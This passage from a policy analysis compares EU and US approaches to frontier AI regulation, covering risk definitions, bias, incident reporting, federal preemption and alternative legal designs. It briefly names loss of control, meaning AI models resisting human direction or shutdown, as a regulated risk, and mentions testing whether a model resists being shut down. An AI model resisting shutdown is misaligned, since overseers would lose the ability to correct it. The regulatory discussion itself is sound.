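2. humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model;
3. enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
4. harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers.

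The first three risks in the Code largely match the behaviours in SB 53. None of the three American laws covers the fourth, harmful manipulation. This risk also brings in a few rights, because the Code mentions damage to democratic processes and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics. Ordinary discrimination in hiring or lending has to go through more steps before the Code covers it.

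| Step | Specified risk, such as cyberattacks | Rights risk, such as discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Automatic | The developer lists it if it could be systemic, then checks it against the definition |
| Testing and estimate of the risk | Required | Required only if the developer identified it |
| Limit on acceptable risk | Measurable levels, based on the model's capabilities | Measurable levels, or other criteria if levels don't suit the risk |
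| Release | Only if the risk is acceptable | Same, if the developer identified it |
| Report to the AI Office | Results, estimates and safeguards | Same if identified; otherwise, how the developer looked for such risks |

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that employers will use to rank applicants. The developer would find it hard to leave discrimination off its first list of risks, because discrimination is one of the Code's examples. It then has to consider the nature and sources of the risk. The Code lists both "discriminatory bias" and the number of businesses and people using the model as possible sources.

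The developer is most likely to exclude the risk at the next step, when it decides whether the risk meets the definition. If the developer concludes that the bias isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, the Code doesn't require it to test the model for bias, set a limit or reduce the risk.

If the developer does identify the risk, it must use state-of-the-art tests, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and allow outside researchers to examine the model after release. It still chooses its own limit, but must justify it and add a safety margin. For example, it could accept a two-point gap between groups in résumé tests. But if the model exceeds the limit, the developer can't release it without first reducing the risk. No American catastrophe law has such a rule, even for biological weapons.

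A developer that stops early also leaves a record, because its report to the AI Office must describe how it searched for risks of all five types. An official can then ask why it rejected discrimination as a risk. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the act, so a developer that wrongly ignored a rights risk could still be in breach of Article 55.

### When is bias "specific" to an advanced model?

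Much depends on the meaning of "specific". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) considers three readings.

The strictest definition would count a risk only if older models don't pose it at all. That would exclude discrimination, but also cyberattacks and biological weapons, since weaker models can give some help with those. The broadest definition would count any risk that comes from abilities the most advanced models have, such as writing text, even if older models have them too. Discrimination would easily qualify. Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition of this kind, but they find that it doesn't fit the Code or the AI Office's guidelines.

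They conclude that the middle reading prevails, so a risk counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. Suppose a frontier model and a three-year-old model both score Black applicants ten points lower than equally qualified white applicants. The risk wouldn't be specific to the frontier model, even if half of Europe's employers used it. If the gap were ten points in the frontier model and two in the older one, the risk might qualify.

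The models that favoured white-associated names in Wilson and Caliskan's hiring audit were built on Mistral 7B, a small model. Critics can cite the audit to argue that bias starts upstream, though it also lets developers argue that bias isn't specific to advanced models.

Other evidence supports the critics. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against it. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors. If this holds in hiring, the risk that every employer rejects the same people grows as models improve. That growing risk is a better argument for treating discrimination as systemic than the size of the gap in any one model.

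Hacker and colleagues argue that the definition confuses which models a law should cover with which risks their developers should assess. A legislature may have good reasons to regulate only the largest models, such as sparing small companies the cost, but that doesn't mean only those models can do widespread damage. The definition also creates a "moving target", because a model can stop being among the most advanced when a better one appears, even though its biases and users haven't changed.

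The DSA avoids this problem. It assigns the heaviest duties to platforms based on their number of users, and then lists the risks those platforms must assess, including risks to fundamental rights. The assignment doesn't depend on whether smaller platforms pose the same risks. American legislators who wanted to include rights in a frontier law could copy this structure.

### Incident reports reach further

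The duty to report incidents is broader than the duty to assess risks. The Code's list includes "an infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", and nothing in the list limits reporting to risks the developer had identified in advance. The deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Harm to which the model led | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
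|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if the harm results from a catastrophic risk |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days | 15 days, if it causes death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk |
| Death of one person | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from loss of control or unauthorised access to the weights |
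| Serious harm to mental or physical health | 15 days | 15 days for bodily injury, on the same conditions |
| Infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | No report |

California's SB 53 is faster in one respect, since it requires developers to report imminent dangers within 24 hours. But its reporting rules normally wouldn't cover a suicide like Adam Raine's. A signatory to the EU's Code would have to report such a death if it established, or suspected with reasonable likelihood, that its model had led to it, though reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

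Hiring is harder because a developer rarely learns that an employer has used its model to discriminate. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to check sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report to them. Signatories could still argue that they don't have to report until a court or regulator has found an infringement, which could take years. They might also argue that one employer's violation is too small to fall under the Code, because all its measures must be interpreted in light of its purpose of addressing systemic risk.

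When a developer reports an infringement, it may also have to revisit its risk assessment. Signatories must consider serious incidents when they next list possible systemic risks, and must update their reports on a model if an incident seriously undermines their reasons for calling it safe. A series of discrimination cases could therefore force a developer to reconsider a risk it had dismissed, whereas SB 53 has no comparable mechanism.

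### What happens in practice?

Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers identify rights risks. Developers send their full reports to the AI Office, but they only have to publish summaries "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Someone rejected by a biased hiring product would probably never see the developer's reasons for not identifying discrimination as a risk.

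METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) hints at how people read the Code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based this template mainly on the Code's safety chapter, but wrote it for an imaginary developer concerned with "potential catastrophic risks". It isn't evidence of what any signatory does. OpenAI's 2025 framework is similarly narrow. But neither document is conclusive, because a company can report to the AI Office on risks that its general framework omits.

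Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only a year later. It is unclear whether the Commission has challenged any developer for leaving out a rights risk, and a few months would be little time to do so.

The Grok images come closest to testing the EU's approach. CSIS lists Grok 3 and Grok 4 among the models above 10^26 operations, so Article 55 should have applied to them, and the Code lists sexual images made without consent as an example of a risk to consider. When the images spread in January 2026, the Commission couldn't yet enforce Article 55, and it investigated X under the DSA. xAI could also have argued that the risk wasn't specific to advanced models, since less advanced image models can digitally undress people too, as Hacker and colleagues note. The EU then added a separate ban on systems that make such images.

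The episode also exposed a weakness in how the two laws interact. Hacker and colleagues point out that under the AI Act's preamble, a large platform that follows the DSA's risk rules is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties for models built into it, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. But X's annual DSA reports hadn't assessed Grok. If each law's enforcers assume that a risk was handled under the other law, the developer may not have to assess it properly under either.

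### Is this an argument for separate laws?

Defenders of narrow American laws can say that even though EU legislators explicitly included fundamental rights, the resulting code treats those rights as secondary. The same might happen to a broader SB 53, and its supporters could then wrongly believe that they had dealt with bias. On this view, it's more honest to leave rights out and write a separate law, as the EU did for sexual images.

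This is a fair warning about drafting, but it isn't strong evidence that separate laws do better. Legislators face pressure to ask less of companies whenever they write a rule. Colorado passed a separate law on discrimination, and legislators removed its main duty before it took effect. The EU's protection of rights was also weakened partly by the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which another legislature could leave out.

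Critics can say that the broad definition still gives regulators ways to act on rights risks. The AI Office can tell signatories about a rights risk, and they must take that information into account. It can also question a developer's reasons for rejecting the risk, or encourage the experts to update the Code. California's attorney general could do none of this about bias under SB 53 unless the legislature changed the definition. So far, though, the AI Office has these powers only on paper. If no developer identified discrimination as a systemic risk in several years of reports, and the AI Office never objected, the broad definition would have done little to address that harm.

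The EU's experience weakens one argument for narrow laws, that a long list of harms distracts developers from the worst ones. Its rules on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are stricter than California's, even though the same law also covers rights. CSIS says the Code generally requires outside evaluations, with exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for developers that can't find qualified evaluators, whereas California's legislature dropped its audit requirement. But the experts kept the focus on catastrophes by ranking the harms, so defenders of narrow laws can reply that a broad law still needs a short list of priorities.

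The EU and the states probably differ because they started from different texts, not because they had different advisers. According to CSIS, Rishi Bommasani, an author of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, was also a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency, and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 before he chaired another working group. The Code's drafters had to explain a statute that already named fundamental rights, while California's legislators started from a bill about catastrophes.

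## Does overriding state law change the argument?

Defenders of narrow catastrophe laws rely on other laws to deal with bias, privacy and manipulation, and the three state catastrophe laws leave those laws in force. A federal law could cover the same disasters as SB 53 but also override state laws on other harms. In 2026 several federal proposals combined narrow duties with limits on state law, but those limits varied widely.

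### Floors and ceilings

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can say expressly which state laws it displaces. If it doesn't, a court can still find a state law preempted because nobody could obey both laws, because the state law obstructs the federal one, or because federal rules leave no room for state rules. Courts often presume that Congress hasn't displaced state law in areas that states have traditionally governed, and Hung (2026) discusses this presumption in connection with AI. But in 2016 the Supreme Court declined to apply it to a statute with an express preemption clause, and the main AI proposals all have such a clause.

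A federal minimum, or floor, lets states require more. Title VII, for example, covers employers with at least 15 employees but lets California cover those with as few as five. A federal maximum, or ceiling, stops states from requiring more. Suppose federal law gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but developers there would have 15 days if it were a ceiling.

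A ceiling can also cover subjects that the federal law doesn't regulate. The extreme case was the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025, which included almost no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### The president's order

President Trump tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order directed White House advisers to recommend legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws, as The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*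 reports. The recommendations, released on 20 March 2026, called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

Neither document displaces a state law by itself. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the president has no authority to displace state laws, so the order has to work through lawsuits and money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could implicitly displace a law like Colorado's original AI Act. EPIC replied that the FTC lacks that power too. The Justice Department also sued over Colorado's act, but the state replaced the act before a court ruled.

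### The bills and drafts

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Its duties for frontier developers closely follow SB 53 and cover only catastrophic risk, although Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. It would also require audits by federally licensed organisations. But it would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, not just frontier models. The federal transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

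In July, the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk is almost the same as SB 53's but adds assistance with a "cyber weapon", so it could cover some attacks directed by a human hacker, which SB 53 leaves out. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the state catastrophe laws provides.

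The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is also much narrower than the June draft's. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The sponsors say they are aiming at the three existing catastrophe laws, even though the clause says "new".

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft treats state laws much as the FRONTIER Act does, with one large addition, a ban on state legislatures and courts suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The draft's federal duties also concern catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before blocking a model.

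| Proposal | State laws displaced | Main exceptions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Laws that specifically regulate the development of any AI model, for three years | General laws, common-law claims such as product liability, rules on deployment and use | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developer duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, states' own purchases and use of AI | In the House, where Trahan is rewriting it |
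| Trahan's November outline | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Stronger state laws | Full text not released |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier laws like SB 53, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Child safety and some other laws | Circulating among lawmakers; Anthropic has promised to revise the preemption wording |

Trahan's outline, published on 19 November, would make the FRONTIER Act's standards a minimum that states could exceed, instead of a maximum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte hadn't agreed to her changes by the start of December. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January will have to start again in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

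Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has also proposed a framework for frontier AI. Londoño (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework* that a federal framework will help consumers and companies only if it is a "unifying, preemptive statute".

### What counts as regulating development?

The dispute over the June draft is mostly about the words "specifically regulating the development". The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

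*Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the sponsors' reading, which is that states could still regulate anything that happens when a company deploys a model or afterwards. Product liability and general laws on civil rights, workplaces, privacy and child sexual abuse material would also survive.

More than 130 organisations and a few legislators rejected that reading in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter of 18 June. They argue that the line between development and deployment "falls apart" because developers can prevent dangerous behaviour only through training. On that view, any rule on behaviour is also a rule on training. This goes too far, because a company can also filter outputs, check ages or block certain users, as xAI did when it restricted Grok's image tools without any sign of retraining the model. But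 these measures often work less well than training, and if a rule were strict enough, training might be the only way to comply.

Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, gives a more careful version of the objection. He thinks courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice, not just at its wording (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that a California ban on selling certain meat in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which federal law barred states from doing. The preemption clause in that case was broader than the one in the June draft, so the comparison isn't exact. If courts followed *Harris*, a state law on deployed products would be preempted if developers could realistically comply only by changing how they build their models.

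Four kinds of state law show how much depends on this.

Both sides agree that the June draft would displace AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, because the sponsors list it among the laws the draft would displace. That list contradicts some commentators' view that the draft would displace only the three catastrophe laws and future laws like them. AB 2013 would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because a summary of training data isn't a disclosure about catastrophic risk.

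Suppose a state required developers to test how their models rank résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, and to publish the results before release. The June draft would probably override this requirement, because testing before release is part of development and the duty would apply specifically to AI developers. The exception for general civil rights laws wouldn't protect it. A state could instead make employers test the products they use, but employers may not be able to fix the model.

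The FRONTIER Act would probably allow the duty to publish results. It might not allow a state to require an outside bias audit, because the sponsors' summary doesn't make clear whether "catastrophic-risk" limits all three displaced areas or only transparency. The sponsors say they want to displace only the kinds of regulation that the act itself provides, which suggests that the term limits all three.

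DLA Piper's lawyers expect laws on companion chatbots to survive the June draft. That seems right for the reminders and crisis referrals that SB 243 requires, which an operator can add without retraining its model. Connecticut's restrictions on optimising a chatbot for engagement are more likely to be overridden, since a company might have to change its training to comply. Bullock says that chatbot laws of this sort "might (or might not)" survive. The FRONTIER Act removes most of the doubt for laws on minors, which it expressly protects, and a law on adults' chatbots would normally fall outside its three areas.

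A civil rights claim like Mobley's against Workday would survive the June draft, because Title VII doesn't specifically regulate AI. If a plaintiff asked a court to order a developer to retrain its model, the developer could argue that the order would regulate AI development, but the argument would be weak because the court would be enforcing a general law. The draft would be more likely to override a statute that spells out what civil rights law requires of AI developers. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly override Colorado's replacement law, although this seems less certain for the parts that bind companies using AI.

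He says the same of a Texas law that bars people from developing AI with intent to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. The sponsors promise to preserve laws on child sexual abuse material, but only if those laws apply generally. A state could still punish someone who used AI to make such images, while losing a law against developing AI for that purpose.

### Would the threat of a lawsuit be enough?

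The June letter also argues that preemption could deter states from enforcing their AI laws even where it would fail in court. On the day the draft became law, AI companies would claim that almost any state AI statute regulates development, and a state attorney general with a small budget might then drop a winnable case. Two days before the letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states gave a similar warning, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

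Some evidence suggests that federal pressure can stop a state without a court ruling. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the original AI Act while the legislature prepared a replacement. Utah's HB 286, a frontier AI bill, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that children might use, a child protection plan. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter. Both states also faced political opposition, so it's hard to say how much the legal threat mattered.

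Other states went ahead despite the executive order. Connecticut enacted SB 5, Illinois enacted its catastrophe law, California restricted automated dismissals, and eight attorneys general sued OpenAI. But a federal statute would give companies a much stronger defence than the order does, so these actions don't show that the June draft would have been harmless. The draft would probably have deterred ordinary discrimination suits least and new duties on developers most, because companies have the most plausible legal argument against those duties. The FRONTIER Act would have a weaker deterrent effect, since its list of three areas gives lawyers less to argue about than the word "development".

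### The case for uniform rules

Frontier models are the same product in every state, and a catastrophe in one could easily harm people in others. Obernolte and Trahan argue that protections "that depend on your zip code are not enough". Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, opposes broad preemption but would let Congress deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

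The federal government could also enforce better rules than the states can. Bullock points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. In Illinois, companies pay their own auditors, who need no licence, so he expects auditors to compete to be the least troublesome. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for frameworks, license auditors and revoke their licences. The federal centre that would run this system now receives $15 million, and the draft would authorise $100 million a year for it.

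Industry's main argument for preemption is cost. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data they need to do it. Small companies might leave states where compliance is too difficult. CCIA estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use, so the figure is weak evidence of what any particular law costs.

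These arguments support some kinds of preemption better than others. Companies' complaint about differing state rules is strongest for chatbots, since California, New York and Connecticut all require different reminders. But the June draft's sponsors say they would preserve those laws. The draft would certainly displace the three catastrophe laws, but these are already nearly identical. The stronger argument for a federal catastrophe law is that it could do more than the states can, and Congress could achieve most of that by setting a minimum standard that states could exceed.

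A floor would have its own difficulties. A state might require faster incident reports but less detailed audits, and someone would have to judge whether its law was "more protective", either as a whole or duty by duty. Companies would also still face different rules in the strictest states.

### Narrow duties and broad preemption

A supporter of SB 53 can oppose the June draft without contradiction, even though both impose duties only for catastrophes. Wiener's defense of SB 53's narrow scope depends on other laws being able to deal with other harms. SB 53 lets legislators pass those laws, whereas the June draft would stop states from passing some of them. Under the draft, no state could make developers test their models for bias before release for three years, and Congress wouldn't have required it either.

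One sensible test is whether a federal law overrides more state law than it replaces. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Mollenkamp in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock would accept federal catastrophe rules that replaced only state catastrophe rules. The June draft fails the test because it sets federal rules on catastrophes but overrides state rules on development in general. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to meeting it, though a supporter of SB 53 might still prefer a federal floor, which would let states pass stronger catastrophe laws later.

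Anthropic set a similar condition in its June 2026 policy framework, saying that Congress shouldn't preempt state law without matching the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argues in comments collected by the newsletter thezvi that the company's October draft fails this condition because it is weaker than the framework and, in places, than existing state laws.

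People who don't want other laws on AI can also consistently support a narrow federal law. Someone who shares Ball's objections to new discrimination statutes could support it because it blocks those statutes. But they couldn't then argue, as Wiener does, that states remain free to fill the gaps.

Broad preemption also strengthens the critics' case for including rights in a frontier law. If California leaves bias out of SB 53, it can still add a duty on developers to its civil rights rules the following year. Under the June draft, only Congress could impose that duty. The draft preserves general civil rights law, but that law is less likely to apply to developers than to other companies.

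## What other ways are there to divide the work?

Legislators have options besides a law like SB 53 and one that imposes the same duties for every harm as for biological weapons. They could add rights and societal harms to the definition of catastrophic risk, or keep that definition and add lighter duties for other harms. They could also add duties for developers to civil rights and privacy law, pass a separate statute for each harm, or rely mostly on lawsuits. Legislators can combine these designs and have tried or proposed versions of all of them.

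### Adding civil liberties to the list of disasters

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. Companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They couldn't release a model without complying, and would be fined at least $1 million a day for violations.

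The programme would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's list of such incidents includes loss of control, weaponisation by an adversary and threats to infrastructure, but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for an incident to qualify.

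However, the bill defines loss of control in seven parts but doesn't define an erosion of civil liberties. Read literally, the word "and" could even require all three kinds of erosion at once, though the senators probably didn't mean that. Officials could design a test of whether a model resists being shut down, but they would have little guidance on how to test for eroded civil liberties.

People already describe the bill in different ways. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), the press release from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, says the programme would track concerns about national security, civil liberties and labour protections. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis by MIRI, a research institute that works on extinction risk, praises the bill's focus on "catastrophic risks and superintelligence" and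 doesn't mention civil liberties. The likely failure of this design is that the vaguest harm on the list gets the least testing, much as discrimination did in the EU's Code of Practice.

The bill has another weakness for people with a rights complaint. The testing would be classified and the formal report on a model would go to the company, so a rejected job applicant couldn't cite the report in court. Congress would, however, receive yearly advice that covered civil liberties.

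In principle, one process can handle both kinds of harm. In the risk-management profile by Barrett and colleagues, a developer identifies foreseeable uses and misuses of a model, assesses how severe the results could be, sets limits on acceptable risk, tests the model, adds safeguards, and then decides whether to go ahead. The developer could follow those steps for both a model's help with pathogens and its ranking of job applicants, with different experts doing the tests.

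A legislature could also adopt a distinction from the profile. In the profile, every developer should consider effects on individuals' rights, but the list of potentially severe or catastrophic factors includes only correlated bias. Under that distinction, one employer's biased instructions would remain a matter for civil rights law, while a bias that spreads from one model into thousands of products would fall under the frontier law.

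### Keeping the definition and adding lighter duties

Utah's HB 286 came close to this design. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a January version of the bill, kept the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion for catastrophic risk. It also covered "child safety risk," which had no such threshold. A large frontier developer whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would have had to publish a child protection plan and follow it.

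The company would also have had to report an incident within 15 days if its chatbot behaved in a way that, in a human, would count as recklessly causing injury or severe emotional distress to even one child. Adam Raine's death could have qualified. The rule applied whichever general-purpose model the chatbot used, even one below the computing threshold. But it covered only chatbots that developers ran themselves, not other companies' apps. The duties were not much lighter than those for catastrophes, since the maximum penalties were the same.

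The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, argued for it on the House floor by telling the story of a teenager who had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. Utah Public Radio (2026) reports that the House then set the bill aside without a final vote. The White House had opposed the whole bill, so its failure doesn't show whether the child safety provisions made it harder or easier to pass.

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, relies more purely on disclosure and doesn't define catastrophic risk. It would have the Federal Trade Commission write rules on what companies must publish about their models' training data, foreseen risks and test results. The results would have to address how a model handles risky questions on 12 subjects, including weapons, cybersecurity, elections, hiring, and loan or housing decisions.

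H.R. 8094 would apply to models with more than 10 million monthly users and to those above 10^26 operations, so it would have covered GPT-4o, which SB 53 probably didn't cover. However, fully open-source models would be exempt, including any that a hiring vendor downloaded and built on. One sponsor, Don Beyer, says the bill would help people spot biases that could lead to rejected housing or loan applications (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* lists the bill's referral to a House committee in March 2026 as the latest action.

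The danger is that companies will publish whatever is easiest to report. H.R. 8094 lists hiring as a subject but doesn't specify a bias test. It calls for information about a model's "precautions", so a developer might report that its model adds a warning when someone asks it to choose between applicants, which wouldn't show which applicants the model would choose.

### Putting developers into civil rights and privacy law

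Colorado's original AI Act would have made developers of decision systems give deployers the information they needed to assess bias. That requirement doesn't depend on the act's other duties. A civil rights agency could require a developer to tell vendors which groups its tests covered, what instructions it used, and what it found. A privacy agency could require the developer to disclose when a model tends to repeat personal data from its training text.

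Lu's *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* goes further, proposing impact assessments by developers, rights for individuals over the systems that affect them, and disclosure duties that make harm easier to notice. She supports the individual rights because assessments often measure effects on people as a group and miss differences among them. For example, a model could treat older applicants fairly on average but treat those with a gap in employment unfairly.

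Barrett and colleagues argue that an organisation should take on a task if it has enough information and ability to act, or has substantially more than others in the supply chain. For a hiring tool, the developer would test the model and describe its training, the vendor would test the finished product, and the employer would monitor whom it selects.

If a statute like this defined the developer as whoever built the decision system, as Colorado's does, it would not cover the supplier of the underlying model, who would need a separate duty. That duty should probably cover only uses the supplier advertises or knows about, since nobody can test a general-purpose model for every possible decision.

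Information is also of limited use if nobody has to act on it. Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the ban on disparate impact, so this design would work best in states such as California, where employers are still liable for disparate impact.

### Passing a law for each harm

Companion chatbot laws and the federal Take It Down Act follow this design. They impose specific duties that legislators can write without first agreeing on a theory of AI risk.

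Dividing laws by type of harm can be difficult because a single use of AI may cause several. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of algorithmic pricing, in which a company uses AI to charge customers different prices for the same product. Collecting customers' data can invade their privacy, some customers may pay more, and the higher prices may fall mainly on one racial or religious group. A legislature could end up with three statutes covering the same software, each with its own definitions and enforcer. It could also pass only the privacy statute and fail to address the unequal prices.

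An essay from October 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, argues for a "harm-centered" alternative. Its author, a legal scholar, considers rules on particular technologies crucial but insufficient. Lawmakers should begin with the interests that AI can threaten, and then write duties that apply across systems and organisations. The essay names four such interests:

- privacy, when a system improperly collects, processes or discloses personal information;
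- autonomy, when it manipulates people's choices or encourages unhealthy dependence;
- equality, when it discriminates or reinforces bias;
- safety, when it causes physical, psychological or security harm.

This scheme combines categories that American laws separate. Under it, a teenager's suicide and a mass poisoning are both safety harms, and discrimination has equal standing with them. The scheme would also suit algorithmic pricing, because a duty to protect equality would apply whether the software set prices or ranked résumés.

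But legislators would still have to decide how much precaution each harm deserves. The same rules can't apply to a model that might help make a nerve agent and one that overcharges people for furniture. Once the duties vary with severity, the law will again need something like a definition of catastrophic risk.

### Relying on liability for foreseeable harm

With general liability, legislators don't have to list harms in advance. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill by Hawley and Democrat Richard Durbin, would apply product liability law to AI systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* says injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. The bill doesn't specify how companies must build their systems.

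A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, according to National Law Review, it could ask a court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and able to pay. That is nearly the reverse of California's employment rules, under which the employer is the clearest defendant. Illinois's SB 3502, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, proposes similar rules for deployers.

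The AI LEAD Act would also void contract terms that waive a customer's rights or rule out a forum or procedure, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. These terms probably include mandatory arbitration clauses, which keep people out of court.

Courts need a way to divide the blame when several companies shape a system. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing an injury through five layers of human choice, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. The layers are the goal set for the system, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and later monitoring. In a hiring case, the developer would be responsible for the training, the vendor for offering the model as a screening tool, and the employer for the cutoff it set.

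That works only if someone sues, and rejected applicants rarely have enough information to do so. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* adds that traditional liability handles AI's harms badly because they are often systemic, hard to trace to a cause, or still only risks of future injury. A purely societal harm may leave nobody with a claim.

### Comparing the designs

Much depends on drafting, so the entries below are judgments about the typical version of each design.

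| Design | Does it reach the developer? | Can anyone test compliance? | Who enforces it? | Cost to small firms | Exposure to constitutional challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add harms to the definition of catastrophic risk | Yes | For bias, yes; for civil liberties, barely | The frontier regulator | Low, unless they substantially modify a covered model | High if key terms are vague |
| Add lighter disclosure duties | Yes | Yes, if the law names the test | The FTC or a state attorney general | Low to moderate | Low for test scores, higher for opinions about manipulation |
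| Put duties in civil rights and privacy law | Only if the definition includes suppliers of general-purpose models | Yes, by checking what the developer handed over | Civil rights and privacy agencies, sometimes private plaintiffs | Moderate, because vendors and employers have duties too | Moderate, since critics say disparate impact rules encourage decisions based on race |
| Pass a statute for each harm | Sometimes, mainly when it runs its own product | Usually | Varies by statute | Low for one statute, high for many | Varies; highest for political speech |
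| Rely on general liability | Yes, if the plaintiff can trace the harm | Not in advance | Injured people and attorneys general | Unpredictable | Moderate, with free speech defences |

The AI LEAD Act would also apply to suits filed after it became law even if the harm came earlier. National Law Review warns that this retroactive liability could raise due process objections. Congress could remove that clause without changing the rest of the design.

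The closest precedent for disclosure requirements is probably *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this probably forced them to express views on controversial subjects. Reporting a measured gap between two groups' interview rates is much closer to stating a plain fact, though a developer could still object that the test reflects a disputed idea of fairness.

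It is unclear how much H.R. 8094 would cost small firms. The bill covers anyone who provides "services from" a qualifying model, which, read literally, would include a start-up that builds a hiring tool on one. It tries to make compliance easier with templates, a three-month grace period for small and new businesses, and an expert to help them. A company that builds on another's model would mainly have to link to the original disclosure and report its own significant changes.

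### What a bias disclosure would contain

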